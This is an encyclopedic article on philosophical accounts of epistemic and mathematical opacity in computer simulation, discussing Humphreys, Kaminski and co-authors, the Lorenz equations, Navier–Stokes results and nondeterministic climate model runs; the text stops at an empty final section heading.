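# Andreas Kaminski on epistemic and mathematical opacity in computer simulation

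## Humphreys's definition and the three forms of opacity

Computer simulation entered science just after the Second World War, in meteorology and nuclear physics, and researchers in most fields now rely on it. In an equation-based simulation, they replace the continuous equations of an established theory with a finite approximation (discretisation), and a computer works out the values step by step. The computer only approximates the solution to the original equations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). There are too many steps for anyone to follow them all from the equations to the result. Philosophers of science call this epistemic opacity, a term introduced by Paul Humphreys of the University of Virginia. Since 2004 they have argued about what exactly it is and whether anything like it existed before computers.

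Andreas Kaminski is professor of philosophy of science and technology at the Technical University of Darmstadt. According to his university profile, he built up and led a department for the philosophy of computational science at the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS) from 2014. In 2018 he and two colleagues from the centre, Michael Resch and Uwe Küster, published a paper in the *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie*. They argued that Humphreys's term "epistemic opacity" covers social, technical and mathematical opacity, and that only mathematical opacity is new with simulation.

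### The definition and the dispute behind it

Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* and later refined it in response to criticism. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss had examined philosophers' large claims for simulation, including the claim that it demands a new epistemology, and concluded that it raises "few if any new philosophical problems". They argued that trust in a simulation depends on whether the computed numbers are close enough to the true solution of the equations, which is a mathematical problem, and on whether the equations describe the real system, which is a problem for every model, including those solved on paper. They did grant one complication. When a model solved on paper fails to fit the data, the fault lies in the assumptions, but when a computed model fails, it may lie in the assumptions or the algorithm,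 and scientists see only the joint effect of both.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008; in print 2009) replied that computational methods push people away from the centre of the pursuit of knowledge. Scientists now have to judge methods that exceed their own abilities, and opacity is the first new issue he lists as a result. On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if and only if there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all of those elements. X can reduce ordinary, relative opacity by learning more, but not essential opacity. Humphreys ascribes this stronger condition to most processes in computational science. His earlier book has a single notion of opacity, and he added the essential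 kind only in this article.

Humphreys attributes the opacity to speed and complexity. The computations are "so fast and so complex" that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. To illustrate the speed, Kaminski, Resch and Küster put a typical simulation at HLRS at 1.6 × 10^17 operations, which would take someone doing one operation a second about five billion years. Humphreys is vague about complexity in the article, so they turn to his book. There he refers to what Stephen Wolfram called computationally irreducible processes, and to David Marr's category of problems that many processes solve by acting at once, so that their interaction is its own simplest description. The three authors find the same idea in both references, that nobody can see how one element of the model affects the behaviour of the whole, so calculation has to replace insight. They develop their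 account of mathematical opacity from this second source, complexity.

Neither source is present in every simulation. Humphreys points out that people ran by hand the first versions of Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation and of Conway's Game of Life. His claim concerns almost all contemporary simulations, and it rests on what people can do in practice.

Humphreys disagrees with Frigg and Reiss about whether an exact solution would change how a model relates to the world. Their example is a double pendulum, whose arm has a hinge in the middle. With the hinge locked, the equation of motion has an exact solution; with the hinge free, scientists have to compute the motion numerically. Suppose a mathematician found a new class of functions that solved the free case exactly. Frigg and Reiss think this would be good mathematics but would leave the relation between model and world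 unchanged, since the symbol for the angle would still stand for the angle. Humphreys thinks the exact solution would remove the opacity between the model and its application. That seems right, but it fits a little awkwardly with the word "essential". If new mathematics could remove the opacity in this case, its cause lies at least partly in the equations and in what mathematicians have so far managed to do with them, and not only in the nature of the human agent.

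The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" makes the definition less precise. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that it leads to a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the state of the model at a given time, they are plainly relevant, but they are also few, and a scientist can read them off the output. If they are small, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Kaminski, Resch and Küster had similarly doubted that anyone needs to check every step, because almost every operation on floating-point numbers (the rounded decimals with which computers calculate) gives a result that is only approximately correct, and a good iterative procedure can keep reducing an error whatever value it started from.

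They then say that this objection falls short because the opacity keeps scientists from knowing *which* errors matter. Beisbart does not see why they retreat from it. Their answer is partly convincing, but it changes the subject slightly. On this version, the scientist lacks an overview that separates the important steps from the harmless ones, and someone could know every relevant element in Humphreys's sense and still lack that overview.

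### Opacity of method

Humphreys defines opacity for processes of any kind. Taken literally, his definition applies even to the way printers bind books, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, since most readers don't know how it is done. Kaminski, Resch and Küster think the context of his argument shows that he means scientific procedure. On their reading, epistemic opacity is *methodological* opacity, meaning that scientists can no longer fully survey and justify the steps of their own method. Their opening example is four runs of one climate program, which gave different results for reasons nobody could determine.

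The narrowing lets them set aside two things that look similar. One is the opacity of nature, an old theme in the theory of knowledge. Inquiry is the attempt to uncover nature's hidden workings. When the method becomes opaque, the problem lies in the means of inquiry itself. If knowledge requires a justification that the knower can follow (a premise they later loosen), it then becomes unclear how far a simulation yields knowledge at all.

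The other is probabilistic judgement. A physicist who gives an atom an even chance of decaying within the hour has said something less definite than "it will decay", but her method is open to inspection and she can defend every step that led her to the figure. The indefiniteness lies in what can be said about the atom. A simulated weather forecast may be both indefinite and opaque, and reporting its probability correctly does not make the computation any easier to follow.

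### Is any of this new?

After narrowing the idea of opacity to method, Kaminski, Resch and Küster turn to Humphreys's claim that simulation is philosophically new. If opacity is what makes it new, opacity should occur only in simulation. They use two bodies of work to argue that it also occurs elsewhere.

The philosophy of testimony studies what people know because others have told them. Classical epistemology pictured a lone knower who justifies a belief by her own experience or reasoning. Hardly anyone meets that standard. No one knows purely on her own authority that bacteria exist, that Japan is an island state, or in which town she was born. Modern researchers depend on others in the same way. One person understands the measuring equipment, another the mathematics, and a third the theory of the object, but none of them understands the whole. HLRS's *Looking Inside Simulation's Black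 Box*, an account of a 2018 workshop in Stuttgart, describes this dependence as a feature of almost all research in science and engineering. Simulation projects are a vivid example, as are large medical studies.

The other argument comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who in the 1930s described the history of mathematics as a growing "technisation" that began long before calculating machines. A technique, in his sense, can be used without knowing where it came from or why it works. For example, someone can use Pythagoras's theorem to compute the longest side of a right-angled triangle from the other two without knowing that Pythagoras was a mathematician or having seen a proof. Kaminski, Resch and Küster extend the point beyond mathematics. Scientists take theorems, classifications, data archives and instruments from one another and fit them into their own arguments, as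 an engineer fits a cogwheel into a gearbox. How these parts work and what justifies them can remain opaque to the person who uses them.

Both arguments make opacity a general feature of science and of everyday life. It is less clear whether they refute Humphreys, because he claimed that simulation is essentially opaque, while the arguments most directly establish relative opacity. The three authors acknowledge this, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber: a modern person may reasonably believe that she *could* look into any of these processes if she took the trouble. But the distinction does not fully answer their arguments. Nobody lives long enough to retrace every instrument, theorem and data set behind a large experiment, and if the shortness of human life belongs to the nature of the agent, much of ordinary science is essentially opaque too.

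Humphreys notes the parallel with social epistemology in one sentence. He grants that when groups divide up work, no one person understands all of it, but says that "the sources of epistemic opacity in computational science are very different." He then turns to agent-based simulations, in which many simple units follow local rules and produce large-scale patterns that nobody would have found without running the program. Kaminski, Resch and Küster find this vague. The example suggests that some opacity has no social origin, but Humphreys does not say which.

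The complaint is fair, but a better reply can be drawn from his own text. He says that no human *or group of humans* can reproduce the computations. In a research team that divides its labour, somebody understands each part, and the members could in principle pool what they know. Likewise, somebody once proved the theorem that others now apply. In a simulation, there is no such person for each of the 10^17 operations. This is a real difference between a simulation and a large collaboration, but it depends entirely on the number of steps, so Beisbart's question about which steps matter arises again.

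### Three aspects of one thing

Kaminski, Resch and Küster propose to make explicit what Humphreys left open by distinguishing three forms of opacity. Opacity is *social* insofar as it arises because people divide work and none of them oversees the whole. It is *technical* insofar as it arises because people use tools without knowing their origin or why they work. It is *mathematical* insofar as it arises because people cannot tell from a mathematical model's structure how it will behave and have to compute its behaviour. The authors stress that the social and technical forms pose enormous practical problems in simulation. These two forms occur everywhere, whereas the mathematical form occurs only in simulation and, the authors add, in some machine learning.

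The authors warn against treating the three forms as separate boxes into which each opaque thing can be sorted. Suppose a programmer links a software library that another group wrote. The library could count as technically opaque to her, because it is a tool she has not looked into, or as socially opaque, because it results from a division of labour. Calling all technical opacity social at bottom, on the grounds that tools are made by cooperating people, does not settle the question. Those people used tools to cooperate, and the division of labour is itself a kind of technique, so the search for the true origin is circular.

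So they treat the three forms as aspects, points of view from which one can ask how opacity came about. The same module can be opaque under two aspects at once. This solves the puzzle about the library but creates a new difficulty. If anyone may redescribe anything under any aspect, mathematical opacity could equally be called social or technical, and the claim that it is unique to simulation fails. They reply that aspects can fit a case better or worse, and that in some cases an aspect does not apply at all. They offer no test of fit, so the argument depends on showing, case by case, that something in a simulation remains opaque after one has accounted for the people and the tools.

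Kaminski and his co-authors use Husserl's remedy for technisation as one way to distinguish technical from mathematical opacity. Husserl called this remedy reactivation, which means going back over a technique until its original meaning and justification are clear again. The user of Pythagoras's theorem can look up a proof, and the programmer can read the source code of the library or ask the group that wrote it. Technical opacity can thus be removed bit by bit, at least in principle. With mathematical opacity, there may be no lost insight to recover. Scientists can get a result from an intractable system of equations by computing it, but this doesn't make the system any more transparent. Kaminski and his co-authors say only that it is often not known whether mathematical opacity can be removed.

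Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, questions the technical half of this contrast. Another of Kaminski's papers claims that people could in principle fully inspect every aspect of a device such as a digital computer, which Boge calls "only half right". Boge's counterexample is the measuring instrument. Even the manufacturer knows only up to a point how an instrument works in detail and relies on rules of thumb and practical experience for much of the rest, and components from different makers interact in ways that add uncertainty. If Boge is right, some technical opacity also resists reactivation, because nobody ever had the full understanding that Husserl wanted to recover. Technical and mathematical opacity can still be distinguished, but by where the opacity comes from rather than by whether it will go away.

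### Newman's objection

Newman (2015) makes a more sweeping challenge, based on software engineering, in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*. Newman argues that when large simulations are opaque, it is because their builders wrote them badly, not because of any human limitation. Well-designed software consists of components with clean interfaces, so engineers can find and correct a fault in one component without tracing every possible path through the program, which Newman agrees is impossible.

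Newman is arguing partly against Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who held that when a climate model fails to match the data, scientists cannot locate the fault and so must judge the model as a whole. They blamed modules that interact continually, features inherited from older models, and "kludges", botched pieces of code that work for reasons nobody quite understands. Newman regards these as known engineering failures with known consequences. In a study of one large, long-lived software system, defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to survive into the next release. Shortcuts early in a project create what engineers call technical debt, which later makes the model more opaque to the modellers.

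This is a strong case against speed as a source of *essential* opacity, and it challenges the view that programs are unreadable because of the limits of the human mind. In the terms of Kaminski, Resch and Küster, however, clean interfaces and good documentation address the social and technical aspects of opacity. They help one group understand what another has built, but they don't change the equations. Even a faultless program for the double pendulum would have to run before anyone knew where the pendulum would swing.

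## How equations become opaque when they are solved by computation

Richard Feynman, borrowing a test from Paul Dirac, said in his lectures on physics that someone understands an equation if she can work out what its solutions are like without solving it. Kaminski, Resch and Küster build their explanation of mathematical opacity on this remark. They distinguish two ways of treating a mathematical model. In an *internalist* treatment, someone understands from the model's structure how each element affects the others and the behaviour of the whole. In an *externalist* treatment, she finds out the behaviour by calculating it. On their account, mathematical opacity arises when scientists can no longer rely on the internalist treatment and have to calculate.

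Their simplest example is the parabola f(x) = ax². A reader can see from the formula that the curve is symmetrical, because squaring removes the sign of x, that it opens upwards if a is positive, and that doubling x quadruples the value. She can also set a = 3, calculate the values 3, 12 and 27 for x = 1, 2 and 3, and plot the points. She can switch between the two methods and check one against the other, but with more complicated equations this is only partly possible or not possible at all.

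### Why calculation takes over

Physicists describe fluids, heat, elastic solids and electromagnetic fields with partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which quantities change in space and time. These equations are short and very general, but they are hard to solve analytically, that is, by finding a formula for the solution. Kaminski and his co-authors point out that two centuries of work have produced only isolated solutions or restricted classes of them. Each typically holds only for particular boundary conditions, meaning what happens at the edges of the region, and these vary enormously in practice. The equations are even harder to solve when a parameter such as viscosity depends on its surroundings instead of staying constant.

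Slow, steady flow through a straight round pipe is one of the exceptions. The volume passing per second is πR⁴Δp/(8μL), where R is the radius of the pipe, L its length, Δp the pressure difference between its ends and μ the viscosity of the fluid. You can see from the R⁴ that doubling the radius gives sixteen times the flow. Nobody has a formula like this for an artery, which bends, branches and has elastic walls.

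So scientists discretise the equations. They cover the region with a grid, replace the rates of change with differences between neighbouring grid points, and let a computer solve the resulting equations. According to the three authors, they thereby lose the functional relation between the boundary conditions and the solution. The pipe formula gives the flow for every radius, but a simulation of an artery gives the flow in that artery only, and someone has to run the program again for a slightly wider one. Fifty runs may reveal a trend, but the engineer is then generalising from cases, much as an experimenter does, and can't see from the equations why the trend holds or where it will stop.

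### The Lorenz equations

The authors' main example of an equation system that resists the internalist treatment comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who in 1963 studied a drastically simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = ρx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x stands for the circulation of the fluid, y and z stand for temperature differences, and σ, ρ and β are fixed numbers. The equation for each variable contains at least one of the others, so no one can solve for any of them separately.

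The 2018 paper gives no parameter values, so this added illustration uses Lorenz's own values of σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Much can be worked out without a computer. Setting all three rates of change to zero gives three steady states, one with the fluid at rest and two with it circulating in opposite directions, at x = y = ±8.49 and z = 27. A standard calculation shows that both circulating states become unstable once ρ exceeds about 24.7, so at ρ = 28 the fluid has no stable steady state. Its motion approaches a strange attractor, a bounded set on which solutions that start close together soon separate.

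None of this shows which way the fluid will be turning at time 30. Predicting that requires computation, and even then the prediction is reliable only for a limited time. Standard numerical estimates put the average growth rate of a small error in the Lorenz system, its largest Lyapunov exponent, at about 0.9 per time unit. An initial error ε therefore grows roughly as ε·e^(0.9t). If ε is 10^-8, the error reaches 1 when t = ln(10^8)/0.9, or about 20 time units. Since x ranges only between about −20 and 20, the forecast becomes useless soon afterwards. Reducing the initial error by a factor of a million, to 10^-14, extends the forecast by ln(10^6)/0.9, or about 15 time units.

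Kaminski, Resch and Küster argue that many nonlinear systems behave as strangely as the Lorenz equations for some choice of parameters, so the Lorenz equations are not a special case. They add that scientists often don't know beforehand whether a model has strange attractors, singularities (where some quantity becomes infinite) or bifurcations (where a tiny change in a parameter changes the kind of behaviour, as happens in the Lorenz equations at ρ ≈ 24.7).

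They conclude that opacity occurs on two levels. Scientists may not know which properties a model has, and even when they do, they may not know how those properties affect its behaviour. Dividing up the work can help with the first problem, because a mathematician can analyse the equations for everyone else, but it does not help with the second. According to the paper, even an expert on the Lorenz equations must calculate where the solution will be at time 30, at least with present mathematical techniques.

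### Four modes of mathematical opacity

Humphreys distinguished only relative and essential opacity. Kaminski and his two co-authors refine this distinction into four modes of opacity, based on the prospects of removing it.

In the *proven* mode, there is a proof that nobody can remove the opacity. Their example is the strange attractor: mathematicians may be able to show that a system has one, but its dynamics remain closed to insight. It is not quite clear what has been proved, however, because sensitivity to starting values and the lack of a formula are separate difficulties. The rule that turns each number x into 4x(1 − x) is chaotic, yet it has an exact solution. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). Prediction fails because every step doubles any error in θ, so an error of 10^-8 makes the result useless after about 27 steps. The method is transparent,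 and the trouble lies in measuring the starting value. A proof that a system has a strange attractor therefore establishes that long-range forecasts from imperfect data will fail, but does not by itself establish that the equations are opaque in the authors' sense.

Opacity is *practically necessary* when people could remove it in principle but only with disproportionate effort. The example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, by which any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. A mathematician can follow the part of the proof that reduces the problem to a finite list of cases, but a computer works through the list. Humphreys had used the same proof to illustrate opacity that comes from speed, so in this mode the opacity comes from the number of steps, which Kaminski and his co-authors otherwise treat as secondary. In a more recent and more extreme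 case, the mathematician Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported an "enormous" proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, produced with an AI model, that existed only as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians still had to extract the strategy behind it.

*Removable* opacity disappears when someone opens the black box or finds an expert who knows the properties of the equations. The authors admit that it comes close to social or technical opacity, and one may wonder why it counts as mathematical at all. If a colleague understands the equations, the problem is a division of labour, which the authors themselves argue occurs everywhere.

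The remaining mode is *unresolved* opacity, where nobody knows whether it can go away. Here the authors' example has been overtaken by events.

### The Navier–Stokes equations since September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of viscous fluids, and the Lorenz equations are a distant simplification of them. In 2018 nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must remain smooth. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a proof produced by an internal AI system, shows that it need not. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region, that makes the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit in a finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the equations fail as a model at that point because a real fluid cannot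 move infinitely fast.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. Three days after the proof, it wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its own evaluation. In November, Tao reported that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, also relying heavily on AI, had proved that the fluid's speed can become infinite even without an external force. Computers have checked both proofs in Lean.

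The three-dimensional equations no longer illustrate the unresolved mode, at least for the question the paper was concerned with. They do not move into the proven mode either, because a proof that some flows break down does not prove that nobody can understand the rest. Mathematicians now know more about the equations' properties, namely that singularities can occur, but an engineer who wants to know how air will flow around a particular wing still has to compute it. The result therefore supports the distinction between the two levels, even though it removes one of the paper's examples.

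For one flow, though, mathematicians have gained the kind of insight that Feynman described. The singularity in OpenAI's proof is a vortex that spirals inward and becomes more slender. If τ is the time left before the singularity forms, the vortex's radius shrinks as τ^(1/2) and its height as τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100, while its characteristic speed grows as τ^(−1/2−h). When τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius becomes a hundred times smaller and the speed slightly more than a hundred times greater. The energy of the core is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, so one can see without running a simulation that it scales as τ^(1/2−3h) and falls to zero.

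The proof that Tao describes for the case without a force combines the internalist and externalist treatments. Its strategy is to construct an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact solution exists close to it. Calculation can therefore be a step towards insight as well as a substitute for it, which fits poorly with the contrast between the two treatments.

### Where in a simulation the opacity arises

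Kaminski and his co-authors also trace the modes through the stages of a simulation, starting with the equations. Without an analytic solution, scientists can say little about how a solution behaves, although they may be able to prove that exactly one exists.

Opacity in the numerical method is initially removable, because people design the method and can keep it transparent. In practice, engineers often put methods together pragmatically, and mathematicians would have to analyse them afterwards. Programmers then turn the method into an algorithm by breaking it into steps that a machine can carry out one at a time. This fragments the method, with mathematical consequences that are hard to trace. The opacity of the computation itself is technical, except for what results from the computer's limited precision in representing numbers.

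On this breakdown, only the equations have an opacity that better design could not cure.

### Degrees instead of modes

The four modes classify opacity by its prospects, while San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* asks how much of it there is. San Pedro argues that Humphreys's definitions allow for degrees, although they read like a yes-or-no test. The same person may come to know more about a process over time, and two people may differ in what they know and in what they are capable of knowing. Even essential opacity can shrink, but only as far as the agent's capacities allow.

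San Pedro's example is a simple pendulum of length L. If θ is its angle and g the acceleration due to gravity, it obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

which he treats as one that scientists have to solve numerically. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. An expert who makes this replacement gets the exact solution θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L)·t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge has turned an opaque process into a transparent one, and hence that computer simulations are not necessarily opaque. He considers the objection that someone who uses the formula is no longer simulating, and replies that choosing and simplifying a model is part of simulation in a broad sense. He also concedes that the opacity may merely have moved into the expert's knowledge.

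The example proves less than he wants. The expert has replaced the model with a narrower one, and the original equation is still as hard to solve for wide swings. At a starting angle of 90 degrees, the true period is 18 per cent longer than the formula gives. The original equation is also less opaque than he supposes. Mathematicians solved it in the nineteenth century with a new class of functions, the elliptic functions. Frigg and Reiss imagined the same kind of solution for the double pendulum. Conservation of energy is enough to show that the pendulum swings to and fro below a certain energy and goes over the top above it.

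That last point supports the idea that opacity comes in degrees better than the small-swing formula does. One can understand nearly all of a pendulum's behaviour without solving its equation. For the Lorenz equations, one can find the steady states and their stability this way, but not the path. For a full climate model, one can learn very little from the equations without solving them. The four modes do not capture these differences, but one can use both classifications.

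San Pedro holds that only the processes in which someone uses equations and algorithms are opaque, never the equations and algorithms themselves, but Kaminski, Resch and Küster locate opacity first in the equations. The Navier–Stokes case supports their view, because before 2026 nobody knew whether smooth flows could break down, whatever program they were running.

### Is mathematical opacity exclusive to simulation?

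If the opacity lies primarily in the equations, it is older than the computer. The Navier–Stokes equations date from the nineteenth century and were hard to analyze long before anyone could simulate them. The externalist treatment also predates the computer. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson published a six-hour weather forecast that he had calculated by hand. It gave a pressure rise of 145 hectopascals in a place where the measured pressure had hardly changed. He could not have predicted this result from the structure of his equations, so his forecast was mathematically opaque by the definition of Kaminski and his co-authors.

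They discuss the reverse case, in which someone runs a very simple model on a supercomputer, and say it is no sensible objection because in practice people use computers for equations that are hard to solve by hand. That is true, but it supports only a claim about practice. The defensible claim is that mathematical opacity comes with externalist mathematics wherever people do it, and that computers made a significant difference by turning a rare and laborious expedient into the normal way of working. This claim also fits their own example of the four-colour theorem, which is neither a simulation nor machine learning. It resembles Humphreys's position, which concerned almost all contemporary simulations and allowed for a few that people had run by hand.

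The authors also extend the claim to some forms of machine learning because, they argue, these too rest on externalist mathematics and have to be justified by their success. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke compare simulation and machine learning in particle physics and doubt that the two cases are alike. The simulations for ATLAS, a large detector at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, use around a million lines of code and many different models, some of them little more than curves fitted to data. Nobody can easily tell what a given combination of models and settings will do. Boge and Grünke attribute this opacity to complexity.

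In deep learning, they argue, the method itself is a further source of opacity. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error, without human intervention. One network that physicists tested for finding new particles had five hidden layers of 300 units each, with on the order of 10^12 paths through them. This complexity also contributes to the opacity. But in a simulation, scientists write each part from some physical model and keep adjusting it themselves, whereas a trained network contains no trace of the steps that led to its final weights.

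Weather models and trained neural networks are both opaque under Kaminski, Resch and Küster's definition, because someone has to calculate to find out what either will do. The definition doesn't capture a difference that matters to the user. A meteorologist can't foresee the joint effect of the terms in her equations, but she knows what each one stands for, whereas a physicist using a trained network usually doesn't know even what the individual weights stand for.

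Boge and Grünke also think that physicists can largely overcome the opacity of the ATLAS simulations. They cite about 70,000 lines of comments on 250,000 lines of code, daily tests of how the components work together, and corrections for known overlaps between models. Like the clean interfaces that Newman recommends, these measures mostly reduce social and technical opacity without changing the equations.

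Kaminski and his co-authors differ most clearly from Boge and Grünke over Laplace's demon, an imaginary mind that computes incomparably faster than any human. Boge and Grünke call opacity *fundamental* only if no agent of any kind could ever obtain all the relevant information, and *contingent* if it depends on the agent's limits. The demon could go through every step of a simulation or of a network's training, so they class the opacity that comes from complexity and the opacity that comes from the method as contingent. They offer Bohmian versions of quantum theory, in which a particle has an exact velocity that no conceivable experiment could find out, as a candidate for fundamental opacity. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, adds that machine-learned models could be another source of it. But a demon that went through the Lorenz equations step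 by step would only have calculated their solution very quickly. Boge and Grünke grant that executing an algorithm is not yet understanding it, and say only that the demon would have an excellent basis for insight. For Kaminski and his co-authors, the opacity would remain until the demon could say how the solution behaves without going through the steps.

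## Why identical simulation runs can give different results

At a workshop in Leogang, Austria, in March 2017, Thomas Ludwig, director of the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) in Hamburg, showed pictures of the water vapour near the equator from four runs of one climate program. The runs used the same machine and the same initial and boundary conditions, so one would expect identical pictures. But the patterns differed, and Ludwig could not say why. They were similar enough to suggest that the differences stayed within limits. Kaminski, Resch and Küster open with this case and return to it after explaining mathematical opacity.

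Nobody can redo so many operations by hand, and a run on another machine would only produce a fifth picture, with no way to tell which of the five was correct. According to the paper, perhaps all the results are correct within the model.

### Rounding and the order of operations

One possible cause is a programming error, such as forgetting to give a variable a starting value. The program then uses whatever number is already in that part of memory, which can change from run to run. If the variable has little influence, the output changes without becoming absurd. Kaminski and his co-authors think programmers could find such an error with effort, but would be unlikely to find it in hundreds of thousands of lines of code written by dozens of people.

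The other candidate is rounding. A parallel computer divides a long sum among many processors and, to save time, may add the partial sums in whatever order they arrive. On paper the order makes no difference. But a computer working in double precision keeps only about 16 significant digits, and between roughly 9 × 10^15 and 18 × 10^15 it can represent only even whole numbers. It therefore rounds 10^16 + 1 back to 10^16, so that

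(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

The discrepancy is usually far smaller. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6.

Two years later, Ludwig offered an explanation in *Bitwise Reproducibility (with Exascale Machines)* (2019). He again showed four runs with identical input, apparently the same ones, each simulating 100 days. The runs came from a test for buying a new computer, in which vendors could choose the settings of the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Faster settings cut the running time from 10 minutes 30 seconds to 8 minutes 41 seconds, but the results then varied from run to run.

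Ludwig blamed a combination of vector instructions, fused multiply-add and dynamic memory management. Fused multiply-add computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. Vector instructions process several numbers at once and work best on data that begin at certain addresses, but dynamic memory management can place data at different addresses in each run. If a list of numbers doesn't begin at one of the preferred addresses, the program may handle the first few singly, which changes how it groups and rounds the rest. IBM's *Optimisation of weather applications on Power and x86 architectures* (2012) gives much the same explanation and points out that the problem can affect even a sequential program.

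So the authors' guess about rounding was close, although the order probably varied inside the processors and not only between them. They had argued that even a later explanation would leave the basic problem unsolved, because the scientists still could not follow the individual steps. They were right about the steps, but the explanation does change the situation, because programmers can now choose to accept the variation in exchange for speed. According to Massonnet et al. (2020), speed, accuracy and reproducibility usually conflict.

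The developers of ICON, the program in the example, do require identical results however they divide the work among processors. Kornblueh (2025) describes a built-in test in which one processor runs the serial version alongside a parallel version, and the program checks during the run that the two states agree bit for bit. This helps developers tell an error in the parallel code from harmless rounding. Ludwig writes that, to get identical results, developers have to give up optimised libraries, high compiler optimisation and balancing work between processors.

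### How the differences grow, and what ensembles recover

A rounding difference in the sixteenth digit matters in a chaotic system such as the Lorenz equations because it keeps growing. A difference of 10^-16 reaches 1 after about 53 doublings. If differences in a climate model doubled once a day, rounding would change the simulated weather in under two months, well within Ludwig's 100 days.

Geyer, Ludwig and von Storch (2021), in *Limits of reproducibility and hydrodynamic noise in atmospheric regional modelling*, compared this effect with ordinary uncertainty about the initial state. They ran a regional climate model from six slightly different initial states on one computer. Ludwig (2024), in *History in Tools Development*, explains that they then ran the model from a single initial state on six different systems. Both sets of runs diverged in the same periods and to a similar degree,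 so changing the computer had much the same effect as slightly changing the initial state. The runs later converged again, and according to DKRZ, they diverged only when north-south differences in air pressure were small.

This is why climate scientists run ensembles, which are sets of simulations with deliberately varied initial states or parameters. They can't tell from a single run whether it will rain in Hamburg on a given day two months ahead, but fifty runs can show how often it rains there in that season, how widely the outcomes vary and whether they fall into distinct groups. Kaminski and his co-authors stress that a chaotic system may obey regularities that are not themselves chaotic, and that ensembles can reveal them. On their account, the four pictures are a small, accidental ensemble.

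That works only if the unintended differences behave like random noise. Researchers test for this by checking whether the output of a changed program falls within the spread of an existing ensemble. Price-Broncucia, Baker and Duda (2024) investigated why climate models repeatedly failed such tests when they used fused multiply-add but passed them after changes of compiler or processor. Ludwig, too, presented his four runs as an example of a *biased* result. The runs in an ensemble also share their equations and usually their mesh, so an error common to all of them does not show up in the spread.

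### Are the equations "not well-posed"?

Kaminski, Resch and Küster say that small differences grow because the equations are not well-posed. They call a problem well-posed if slight changes in the parameters or in the initial or boundary conditions cause only slight changes in the solution. They say that problems described by nonlinear partial differential equations are not well-posed, including fluid mechanics in general and weather and climate prediction in particular.

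The term "well-posed" comes from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, whose definition is less strict on this point. It requires that a solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data. Continuity means that one can make the error in the solution as small as one likes by making the error in the data small enough. The Lorenz equations meet this condition over any finite time. By time 30, an error in the starting values grows by a factor of about e^27, or 5 × 10^11, so an answer accurate to within 0.1 requires starting values accurate to about 2 × 10^-13. Meteorologists could not measure anything that precisely, but the required precision is finite. Numerical analysts call such a problem ill-conditioned.

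Reconstructing a metal rod's past temperatures from its present ones is ill-posed. Heat flow smooths out fine ripples in temperature fastest. In suitable units, a ripple of wavenumber k (finer ripples have larger k) shrinks as e^(−k²t), so going backwards in time it grows as e^(k²t). Going back by t = 0.1 magnifies an error with k = 10 about 22,000 times and one with k = 20 about 2 × 10^17 times. Even finer ripples grow faster still, so no degree of accuracy in the data is enough.

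A nonlinear problem can still be well-posed. Chongsheng Cao and Edriss Titi proved in 2007 that a standard set of nonlinear equations for large-scale ocean and atmosphere flow is well-posed for all time, though ICON uses a different set. OpenAI's proof shows that a smooth solution of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can cease to exist, which violates Hadamard's first condition. That violation is unrelated to why four runs of a climate program differ.

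The explanation of Ludwig's pictures still holds after the correction, because it requires only that errors grow a great deal during the simulated period. But the authors' sharp division between two classes of problem no longer holds. They suggest that, with a fine enough mesh, we can at least expect the discretised version of a well-posed problem to respond mildly to small changes. The Lorenz equations are well-posed in Hadamard's sense over any finite time, yet they don't respond mildly. The relevant difference between problems is how much errors grow over the period of interest, which is a matter of degree.

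The authors' wording may be closer to the truth for a model that Lorenz studied in 1969. In this model, errors spread from small eddies to larger ones, and they spread faster when the eddies are smaller. On a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the eddy size multiplies the time an error needs to reach eddies twice as large by 0.63. These times add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7, times the longest of them, however small the eddy in which the error began. Past a certain point, better data would hardly extend the forecast, and in the limit continuous dependence would fail. In a real fluid, viscosity suppresses the very smallest eddies, so the limit is never quite reached.

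### What the mesh adds and removes

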